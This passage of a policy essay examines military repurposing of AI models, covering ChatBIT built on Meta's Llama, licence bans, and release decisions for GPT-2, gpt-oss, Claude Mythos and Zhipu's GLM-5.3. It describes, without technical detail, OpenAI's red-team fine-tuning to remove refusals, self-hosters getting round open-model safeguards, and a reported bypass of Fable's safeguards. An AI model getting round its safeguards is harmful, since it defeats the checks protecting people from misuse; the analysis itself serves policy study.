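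Hickey's best example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that could stop short- and medium-range missiles but was of little use against Russia's longer-range ones. When the United States planned in 2009 to deploy it against Iran, Vladimir Putin approved. The system's narrowness made the American assurance believable. A general model can't support such an assurance, because its owner can turn it to another task and a rival has to assume that they might.

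Hickey argues that open weights make matters worse because more armed forces can adapt a model without its developer's safeguards. He thought company policies provided some guardrails, partly because every developer of frontier models was American, but that part of his argument is out of date now that Chinese companies publish strong models of their own. His employer also had a commercial interest in the comparison because it sold access to closed models, but his point about safeguards still holds.

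American and Soviet officials could not tell each other's intentions from dual-use laboratories, and Enemark notes that states in this position tend to judge rivals by their capabilities. If governments did the same with AI, they would treat every capable civilian model in a rival country as a military asset.

Openness can also help states assess one another's military AI. Hickey himself points out that anyone can test a publicly available model and share the results, usually without exposing trade secrets or intelligence. If an army builds on an open model, a foreign government can download the same model and learn roughly what the army started with. It could learn much less about a closed model that a company had secretly adapted for its defence ministry.

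Boulanin and colleagues also consider the balance of power. They find plausible dangers in both open release and restriction, and do not choose between them. Open release may strengthen military and malicious users, but restriction can be destabilising because countries that feel shut out may respond with trade measures or new weapons.

This reply is right about capability. But an army usually keeps its fine-tuned version secret, along with the data used to fine-tune it, which Hickey thinks would reveal more about the army's aims than the general data behind the original model. A foreign tester would learn what the original model could do, but not whether the army used its own version to schedule repairs or to choose targets.

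Hickey looks to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 for remedies. Under that treaty, American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles and watched their destruction. He proposes that states agree on red lines, share test results, use AI to analyse satellite images and other intelligence, and limit the weapons to which models may be attached. He also suggests a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let members make unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. States would examine each other's models in structured tests, starting with allies. He concedes that inspecting the software inside a weapon would be difficult, because its owner could change it after the inspectors left. Limits on the weapons themselves are easier to check and would apply whether the model inside was open or closed.

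Enemark reports a more modest proposal for biodefence from a group of campaigning organisations, under which governments would disclose the type and location of every project but could keep the results confidential. Armed forces could similarly declare which base AI models they had adapted and for what broad tasks. If a base model were open, other countries could test it themselves, though they would have to take the declared task on trust. The biological declarations are a discouraging precedent, since the United States omitted its three most contentious projects from its own.

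## Llama, ChatBIT and licence terms against military use

Governments keep most details of their military AI secret, but in June 2024 six Chinese researchers disclosed in a paper that they had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work, on Llama, a family of open models from the American company Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use. Reuters reported the paper on 1 November 2024, and within days Meta announced that American defence agencies could use Llama. The episode is the best available test of how well licence terms work as oversight.

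### What the researchers built and measured

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wanted to help analysts of open-source intelligence (information from public sources). They said language models made up facts too often for military analysts to rely on them. To fix this, they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online.

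*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), counted three institutions behind the ChatBIT paper, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The journal's record lists four: two institutes of the academy, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. Four of the six researchers, including the lead author, worked at the universities, and Beijing's natural science foundation funded the work. A developer screening users for military ties could easily have taken the project for ordinary academic work.

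The team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American academics had fine-tuned from the same Meta model. They scored both with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These margins are small on scales that usually run to 100, and a model trained on military dialogues ought to beat a general one on military questions.

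Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gave more accurate and reliable information. Their scores are weak evidence for that, because an answer can share most of its words with the reference and still get the important fact wrong. They also gave examples, but they chose these themselves. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports one in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong.

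News coverage made the model sound stronger than this. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had beaten some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4, and noted that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. Cheung's analysis applies the 90 per cent figure to Vicuna. The figure was exaggerated even for Vicuna, because its developers had claimed only that GPT-4, acting as judge, rated its answers at about 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT's, which then ran on an older model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* applied the figure to ChatBIT itself. The abstract of the ChatBIT paper compares the model only with Vicuna.

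There is no public evidence that ChatBIT entered service. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm its capabilities, and the paper did not specify whether anyone was using it. The researchers planned to explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions in later research. According to Cheung, they considered the model ready for answering questions and supporting operations, but developers often consider their own models ready. A working tool of this kind is still plausible. Haver (2025) judged in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used foreign and open models to develop intelligence tools.

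Researchers at the state aviation group AVIC used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming settings in simulated air combat. Cheung reports that scores for jamming strategy rose by roughly 25 to 31 per cent.

### How much an old model gave the PLA

Meta's defenders argued that the Chinese military had gained very little. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. Meta also said the role of one "outdated" model was minor compared with China's investment in AI, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*.

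Pineau's comparison is partly misleading because the ChatBIT team didn't have to train a model from scratch, which takes trillions of tokens. Meta had already done that. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned their model on only about 70,000 conversations. ChatBIT's small dataset is a reason to doubt that the model was very good, but it also shows how cheaply a military laboratory can adapt a model that someone else has already trained.

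The point about age is stronger. By June 2024 LLaMA-13B was more than a year old, and Chinese companies were publishing capable open models of their own, so the researchers could have started from one of those. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar", given how closely Chinese and American AI scientists worked together.

Cheung took the episode more seriously. He called it the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, and argued that such adaptations were improving China's defence capabilities. The published results support the first claim much better than the second. The PLA's main gain was probably practice. A team that has collected 100,000 military dialogues and learned to fine-tune one model can repeat the work on a better one, so the dataset will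 probably stay useful for longer than the model. But the researchers could have gained the same practice on a Chinese model, so it is hard to attribute much of this gain to Meta's decision to publish.

### Why the licence did not stop them

Which licence terms applied to ChatBIT depends on which model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the original LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B, so the older and stricter terms almost certainly applied. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed only non-commercial research and forbade use for "military purposes" or surveillance. The licence ended automatically if a user broke its terms, and disputes were to go to courts in San Mateo County, California.

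Meta gave the weights of that version only to researchers who applied for them, an arrangement similar to the need-to-know access the NSABB had wanted for the bird flu papers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Gottron and Shea had foreseen this weakness in the plan for the papers. Nobody has said publicly how the ChatBIT team got its copy, but after the leak it would not have needed Meta's approval.

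With Llama 2, Meta made the weights much easier to get, and its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to the military, warfare and espionage. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that the company cannot view what users type into a downloaded model or what the model produces. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* gives an e-mail address for reporting violations, so Meta depends on others to notice them. ChatBIT came to light because its makers described it in a journal, which an army trying to hide such a project would not do.

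If Meta had sued, it would have had to bring the case in San Mateo County against researchers at Chinese military institutes, who could have ignored the summons. If it had won, it would have needed a Chinese court to enforce the judgment against the PLA's own research academy. The licence would already have ended when the researchers put the model to military use, but Meta could not check whether they had stopped using it. Meta responded only with a statement from Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

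Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". This is fair for a foreign army, but not for everyone. Meta's terms also require any service with more than 700 million users to ask for a separate licence. That rule is much easier to enforce because the few companies with that many users are well known and have money and reputations to lose in countries where Meta can sue them. The military ban is also a real obstacle for an American defence contractor, because its lawyers will read the licence.

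A laboratory that cared about the legal position could also have picked another model. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2024) published a list by Kevin Klyman of models without any acceptable use policy. Several had standard open-source licences that allow almost any use. One developer's ban therefore diverts a careful user to another developer's model.

### Meta's exception for American defence

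In early November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. The company's announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), lists 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Microsoft. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and that Scale AI was fine-tuning it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

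Clegg's announcement does not mention ChatBIT, though its timing made it look like a reply to Reuters. Meta must have been preparing the change before the report appeared, because some of the projects were already under way and 14 companies had signed up. The report may have affected when Meta announced the change or how it argued for it. Clegg mainly argued that some open AI standard would spread around the world whether or not the United States took part, and that an American one would be better than a Chinese one.

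Meta kept its ban on military use but made an exception for chosen users. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which accompanied its 2025 models, still forbids military, warfare and espionage uses. In its FAQ, Meta invites other government agencies with a prohibited use to write in and request an exception. The ban began as a rule about purpose, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, and became a rule about who the user was.

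Meta later extended access to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States, according to *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025). In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, said the company would consult the US government before adding others. Meta was in effect deciding which countries could have a military technology, as an export control office does, but it could not block access because it had already given the weights to anyone who wanted them.

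The exception therefore mattered mainly to American contractors and changed little for the PLA. Until November 2024, the ban had restrained the US military more than the PLA, because a firm like Lockheed Martin risked breaching its licence if it built a military tool on Llama, while the ChatBIT team faced no practical penalty for doing so.

Public evidence of what the American military has done with Llama comes mostly from companies that benefit from the work. Kaplan wrote that Llama had helped to develop tools for the US military and security agencies, and described in detail a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command that used AI with augmented and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs. Scale AI produced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 for tasks such as planning military operations, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Neither account gives the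 number of users or shows that a unit adopted the tool permanently. Nobody outside these projects has established their military value, which is also the reason for caution about ChatBIT. Neither Meta nor the Defense Department appears to have published a similar account for 2026.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose main products are closed models. American forces evidently want open models as well as the most capable ones.

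### Meta's newer models

Meta's commitment to open models has wavered. In 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, without the weights, as *Life After Llama* reports. In August it announced that it would concentrate on open models and released an essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It also published a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a larger one. In September, however, it would not say whether it would publish the weights of its newest model, Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

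Meta released the larger open model on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and reports that it can run on two desktop computers. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping a stronger model, Muse Wonder, to itself.

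For military use, the licences matter more than the sizes of the models. Meta's download page for the small model, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that has no list of forbidden uses. Amanda Brock, the head of the industry group OpenUK, called the new terms "markedly different from Llama" because they carry no commercial restrictions (Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). They carry no military restrictions either, so a PLA laboratory could fine-tune Muse Glimmer, which has more than twice as many parameters as ChatBIT, without breaking Meta's terms, whatever export law might require.

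Meta assessed Muse Glimmer before release and rated the risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower. These categories, like President Biden's 2023 definition, leave out an army's ordinary staff work.

Muse Spark Open has a separate licence, the Muse Model License. Meta's announcement describes the licence terms as commercial limits that let many developers use the model for free, and does not discuss military use.

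Dropping the military ban from Muse Glimmer's licence reduces protection only slightly, because Meta could never enforce the ban against a foreign army. But it removes an obstacle for companies that obey licences, including contractors in countries to which Meta had not granted an exception. Meta could also no longer call a version of ChatBIT built on Muse Glimmer unauthorised.

### The defence case for open models

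The fullest argument for military use of open models came out three months before the ChatBIT report. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Dahlgren (2024) considers what the Pentagon would lose if the government restricted open models. Dahlgren treats training a model as defence production, whereas earlier debate had treated open models as a question of safety. On this view, a rule about publishing weights could affect the military's suppliers much as a rule about shipbuilding would.

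His main argument is about competition. Training a large model costs so much that a few companies could come to dominate the market, as happened when American defence firms merged in the 1990s. If good open models exist, smaller firms can build military tools on them without training their own. Open models also allow competition after the purchase, because a military system needs new fine-tuning as conditions change. Only the developer can do that work on a closed model, but the Pentagon can ask several firms to bid for it if the model is open.

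Dahlgren compares this with a nearly $70 billion Army programme for a new assault aircraft. The Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder had not offered enough of the technical data that other companies would need to maintain the aircraft. He regards model weights as equivalent to that data.

He also argues that the Pentagon can run an open model on its own computers, add classified information and avoid vetting an outside developer. Researchers can examine the weights to find weaknesses or work out why a model gives false answers, a fault he says has held back military adoption. He adds that open models suit specialised tasks that large companies neglect, such as searching documents by meaning.

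Dahlgren calls all this preliminary. He does not estimate the savings, but he recommended that the Pentagon record where its systems use open models so that someone could. He mentions the worry that published weights help adversaries but does not weigh it against the benefits.

The Pentagon likes being able to run a model privately and fine-tune it on secret data, and the ChatBIT team needed much the same freedom. Kaplan lists these features as reasons why Llama suits national security work, but they also prevent Meta from seeing what the PLA does with it. Nobody can publish weights that give this freedom to only one army. Clegg and Kaplan wrote as though Meta were granting access to America and its allies, but Meta was only giving them permission to use weights that other countries could also obtain.

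The aircraft example also supports a different conclusion from the one Dahlgren draws. The Army wanted the technical data for itself and its maintenance firms, and nobody suggested publishing it. A defence ministry could similarly pay an AI company for the weights of a closed model and the right to let other contractors work on them. Dahlgren thinks closed developers are unlikely to agree. That is a reasonable guess about companies whose weights are their main asset, but the Army's willingness to pay $3.6 billion more for an aircraft suggests that the price could be high. Such a deal would provide local control and some inspection, but not the many small suppliers and outside researchers that come with public release.

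The strongest reply to the ChatBIT worry is that withholding American models would now deny the PLA very little. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one. He estimates that the new releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. The PLA has been buying systems based on Chinese models, while the Pentagon would find it hard to trust Chinese models with classified work. If American companies stopped publishing weights, the American military would probably lose more than the Chinese military.

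This makes the case for open release stronger in 2026 than it was when Dahlgren wrote, but that case depends on American open models staying behind. If an American company published a model well ahead of anything available in China, the PLA would gain something it could not get at home, and no clause in the licence would prevent it. David Meyer (2024) wrote in Fortune on 5 November that Meta might struggle to convince the US government that a truly open standard for AI was in the interest of national security. So far the government has not had to decide, because the strongest American models, including Meta's own, are closed.

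## Release decisions at AI companies, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

American developers decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights, and they usually assess the risks themselves too. OpenAI began this kind of self-review with GPT-2 in 2019. No regulator told Meta to keep its strongest models closed. Fouchier's bird flu paper, by contrast, had to be reviewed by an advisory board, a journal and a Dutch ministry, none of which worked for him.

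### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, but at first it published only the smallest, with 124 million. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), written mostly by OpenAI staff, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or mass-produce abuse on social media. OpenAI released the next two sizes in May and August and the largest in November, and it looked for signs of misuse between releases. It called this approach staged release.

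OpenAI itself reviewed GPT-2, with help from four university groups it had picked. Cornell studied how easily disinformation written by a model deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Texas examined whether software could still detect the model's writing after it was fine-tuned, and a group at the University of Oregon looked for bias. The partners got the larger versions early, or a secure way to query them. This was need-to-know access on a small scale, and it took a lot of work because OpenAI had to negotiate terms with each partner. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting each researcher once for several models. They also warned that every extra partner makes a leak more likely.

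The evidence on misuse came largely from public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. OpenAI's staff found people there discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention around the announcement had prompted the discussion. The Cornell group also reported that making the model larger brought diminishing returns in how well its text fooled readers.

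Watching forums could not reveal state-backed groups, the users who matter most for military repurposing. Solaiman and colleagues considered these groups the hardest to observe and the most likely to have both the resources and the motive to misuse GPT-2. They wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them and that governments and specialist companies were better equipped. They also knew that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2.

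OpenAI eventually released all of GPT-2, so the review changed only the timing of the release. The review had more effect on other people. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated the model and planned to publish his version but decided against it after talking to researchers. Hugging Face decided not to release some of its own language models. Like the biologists' moratorium of 1974, staged release was not legally binding but still persuaded some people to hold back.

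Some researchers disagreed with OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own copy in August 2019, partly to show that a malicious group could easily make one. Gokaslan also objected to the length of OpenAI's delay, since people who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were, and argued that researchers therefore needed open access to build defences. A team at the University of Washington gave a similar reason for releasing Grover, a model it had designed to write fake news.

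*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces both sides of this argument to computer security. Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker first and publishes later. OpenAI borrowed the term for this practice when it called staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The practice suits software because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet, but there is no such fix for people's readiness to believe what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant share of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this happens more often with AI research than with software flaws.

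They also rejected the argument that a team may as well publish because another team soon will. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That question is useful when a field can agree on an answer, but the Brown students had already shown that the AI field could not.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 5 August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, having postponed the release in July. Developers had usually assessed open models by measuring how often they refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) points out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify.

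So the team, all at OpenAI, took the role of an attacker. They made a version of the larger model that almost never refused, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not have built such a model from scratch. They kept the altered versions private.

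OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, a policy that tracks three kinds of severe risk. The third, AI that improves itself, seemed too remote for this treatment. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the extra training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still fell short of human experts at spotting errors in laboratory procedures. On all but one of OpenAI's own tests, it scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below High. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, found it similar to o3 on average and about three to five points better than R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

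The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered model scored slightly below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and no model Wallace and colleagues tried could break into any of the simulated networks unaided.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biological material in some of the model's training data. The model did about as well on biology questions as a similar OpenAI model trained without the cut, so the measure seems to have achieved little.

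OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also describes an outside review of the method by SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers read an early draft, saw unpublished details and had an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent, for example by adding a new test and more training data. This is an improvement on 2019, when OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2 but nobody outside checked the company's method of judging risk. But like the NSABB, the reviewers could only advise, and OpenAI had chosen them.

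OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss depended heavily on how it compared with models already available. At first, OpenAI compared it mainly with R1. Partway through the review, Chinese developers released two more strong open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Other developers' releases thus made it easier for OpenAI to release gpt-oss, which is close to the reasoning that Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to exclude.

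Wallace and colleagues recognised that if every developer asks only whether its model adds much risk beyond the last one, a series of small steps can carry open models to a dangerous level. They therefore recommended also considering the absolute level of risk, as their comparison with High was meant to do. In OpenAI's defence, withholding gpt-oss would have denied an attacker very little in August 2025. The comparison with rival models may even have overstated what gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same extra training.

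Neither the study nor the model card reports a test of ordinary military uses, such as sorting intelligence reports or planning supplies. The hacking tests are somewhat relevant to military use because armies and intelligence services attack computer networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles. They added that a well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay hidden inside a network.

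OpenAI could easily have tested the model on military staff work, such as summarising intercepted messages, but would have found it hard to act on the result. The model would probably have done well after fine-tuning, as ChatBIT's makers said theirs had, but the framework sets no level at which such skill becomes unacceptable. OpenAI had also accepted its Pentagon contract a few weeks earlier, so it could hardly have treated military usefulness as a harm in itself.

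### Claude Mythos Preview and need-to-know access

Eight months later, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A reviewer who looked only at the model's intended use would have classed it as a programming assistant and missed that skill.

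The main concern was cyberattack, and the first evidence came from Anthropic's own testers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could find complex flaws in software. They were most worried that it could turn flaws into the parts of an exploit (a working attack that uses a flaw) and join those parts into a complete attack. Anthropic published a 244-page account of its tests, its first for a model it was not putting on sale.

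The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and noted that Mythos Preview had found subtle bugs that had survived for many years in heavily tested software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said models of this class had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare noted that the model could chain minor flaws into serious exploits. All three companies had received early access from Anthropic, so their praise is not fully independent, but it agrees with what the testers had reported.

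Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders a head start, instead of selling it to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source security.

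This is the need-to-know access that the bird flu reviewers wanted in 2012 and could not get. It works because customers never hold the model's weights. They send requests to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or three large cloud providers. Anthropic chooses who gets access, sets their security requirements and can cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

The arrangement still has gaps. A member who learns of a flaw from the model could misuse it or reveal it before anyone fixes it. A thief could also steal a member's login or the model's weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. A rival can also distil a model from its outputs alone, so hosting protects the weights better than the abilities,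 although a short list of vetted customers makes copying harder.

Anthropic has since turned the restriction into a standing system. Its strongest models now come in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public version, Claude Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with safeguards that block or limit risky work in fields such as hacking and biology. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos. The company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

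### An open model from Zhipu, five months later

Meanwhile, other developers were catching up. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months at hacking. In July 2026, it put the gap at four or five months for the latest Chinese models, but warned that the estimate did not show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's more recent jump.

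Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, had already released an open model, GLM-5.2, on 13 June. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws, at least when testers set it narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 was less able to build attacks, the skill that had worried Anthropic most.

Zhipu announced its successor, GLM-5.3, in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained this model to find flaws. Zhipu then reviewed its own release, somewhat as Anthropic had. It gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights. Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons.

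But the delay was only two weeks, about half the wait Gokaslan had thought normal for a software flaw. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu chose temporary guardrails, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Zhipu had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Such systems protect a service that the company runs, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2026), had noted of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards.

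In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite this finding in a joint report on Chinese open models, which also covers Zhipu's links to the PLA. The committees don't name the American developer or the model, which was almost certainly GLM-5.3. They add that NIST identified the model as the most capable at hacking of any open model so far.

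An American company has a commercial reason to call a free Chinese rival dangerous, so the unnamed developer's word alone would be weak evidence, but Zhipu's own scores are compatible with it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding flaws, just ahead of Mythos 5, the model that replaced Mythos Preview in June. On a test of building exploits, it scored 54.4 per cent against 78 for Mythos 5. NIST had earlier given Kimi K3, another Chinese open model and the leader at the time, 32 per cent on that test, though the testers may have run it differently. GLM-5.3 could be well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits and still match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April.

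### What the five months bought

By early June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement does not give the number they had fixed. Anthropic wrote that the delay now came from checking reports, telling the people responsible and getting them to install a patch, rather than from finding flaws. Many members had also begun using the model to write patches.

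Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need the most advanced tools, so its roughly 200 members were a tiny share. The head start also helped organisations outside the group, because many members maintain software that others rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a patch protects only those who install it, and the operators slowest to do so are also the least likely to have had access.

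On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. Zhipu took about three months and gave its model away, so institutions that planned around the forecast had much less time than they expected.

Open weights also help defenders. Zhipu published a list of 2,436 flaws that it had found in 269 open-source projects, and a small firm that Anthropic would never have vetted can now run GLM-5.3 on its own code. Attackers can use open models too. The House committees describe how an intruder broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on an older model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If a weaker model was enough, many organisations had evidently not used the summer to fix even their easier problems.

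Five months still helps when the harm comes through software flaws, because GLM-5.3 cannot exploit any flaw patched in that time. Staged release fits this case far better than it fitted GPT-2, for the reason Shevlane and Dafoe gave. It would fit ordinary military repurposing least. If a developer delays a model that a foreign army wants for planning supplies, the army gets it later, but nobody has anything to patch in the meantime. The delay would help only a rival that used the time to get further ahead.

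### Who can overrule a developer

OpenAI rejected half of its outside reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss, and the reviewers could not appeal. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, decide who gets early access to a model. Researchers would then be freer to publish unflattering findings, because the developer could not punish them by withdrawing access. Nobody appears to have set up such a board, which would have chosen the testers but had no power to stop a release.

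Özcan and colleagues call the existing reviews voluntary and dependent on each company. They note that Meta released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They also note that in 2025 Anthropic flagged a possible risk of its closed model Opus 4 helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons, while DeepSeek published an R1 update that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company's caution places no duty on another, and GLM-5.3 is a later and stronger example. It doesn't prove that R1 was as risky as Opus 4, because general benchmarks do not measure danger.

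The US government overruled one release in 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate those users quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not responded seriously.

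The order used export controls, which had also hindered sharing of the bird flu papers in 2012. Need-to-know access had become technically easy since then, but the company providing it still needed the government's permission to include foreigners. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for a list of approved organisations, which he could change "at any time". For those few days the government, rather than Anthropic, decided who had access.

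Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. The administration had cited the danger that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies might misuse such models, so military repurposing was part of the reason for the order, though it had played no part in OpenAI's tests.

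Anthropic objected mainly to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent procedure set out in law and based on technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in saying so while its products were offline, but the objection is sound. Biologists who apply for federal money under the July 2026 policy at least know which seven outcomes reviewers will look for and how long the review should take, whereas Anthropic learned the government's standard for Fable 5 after it had released the model.

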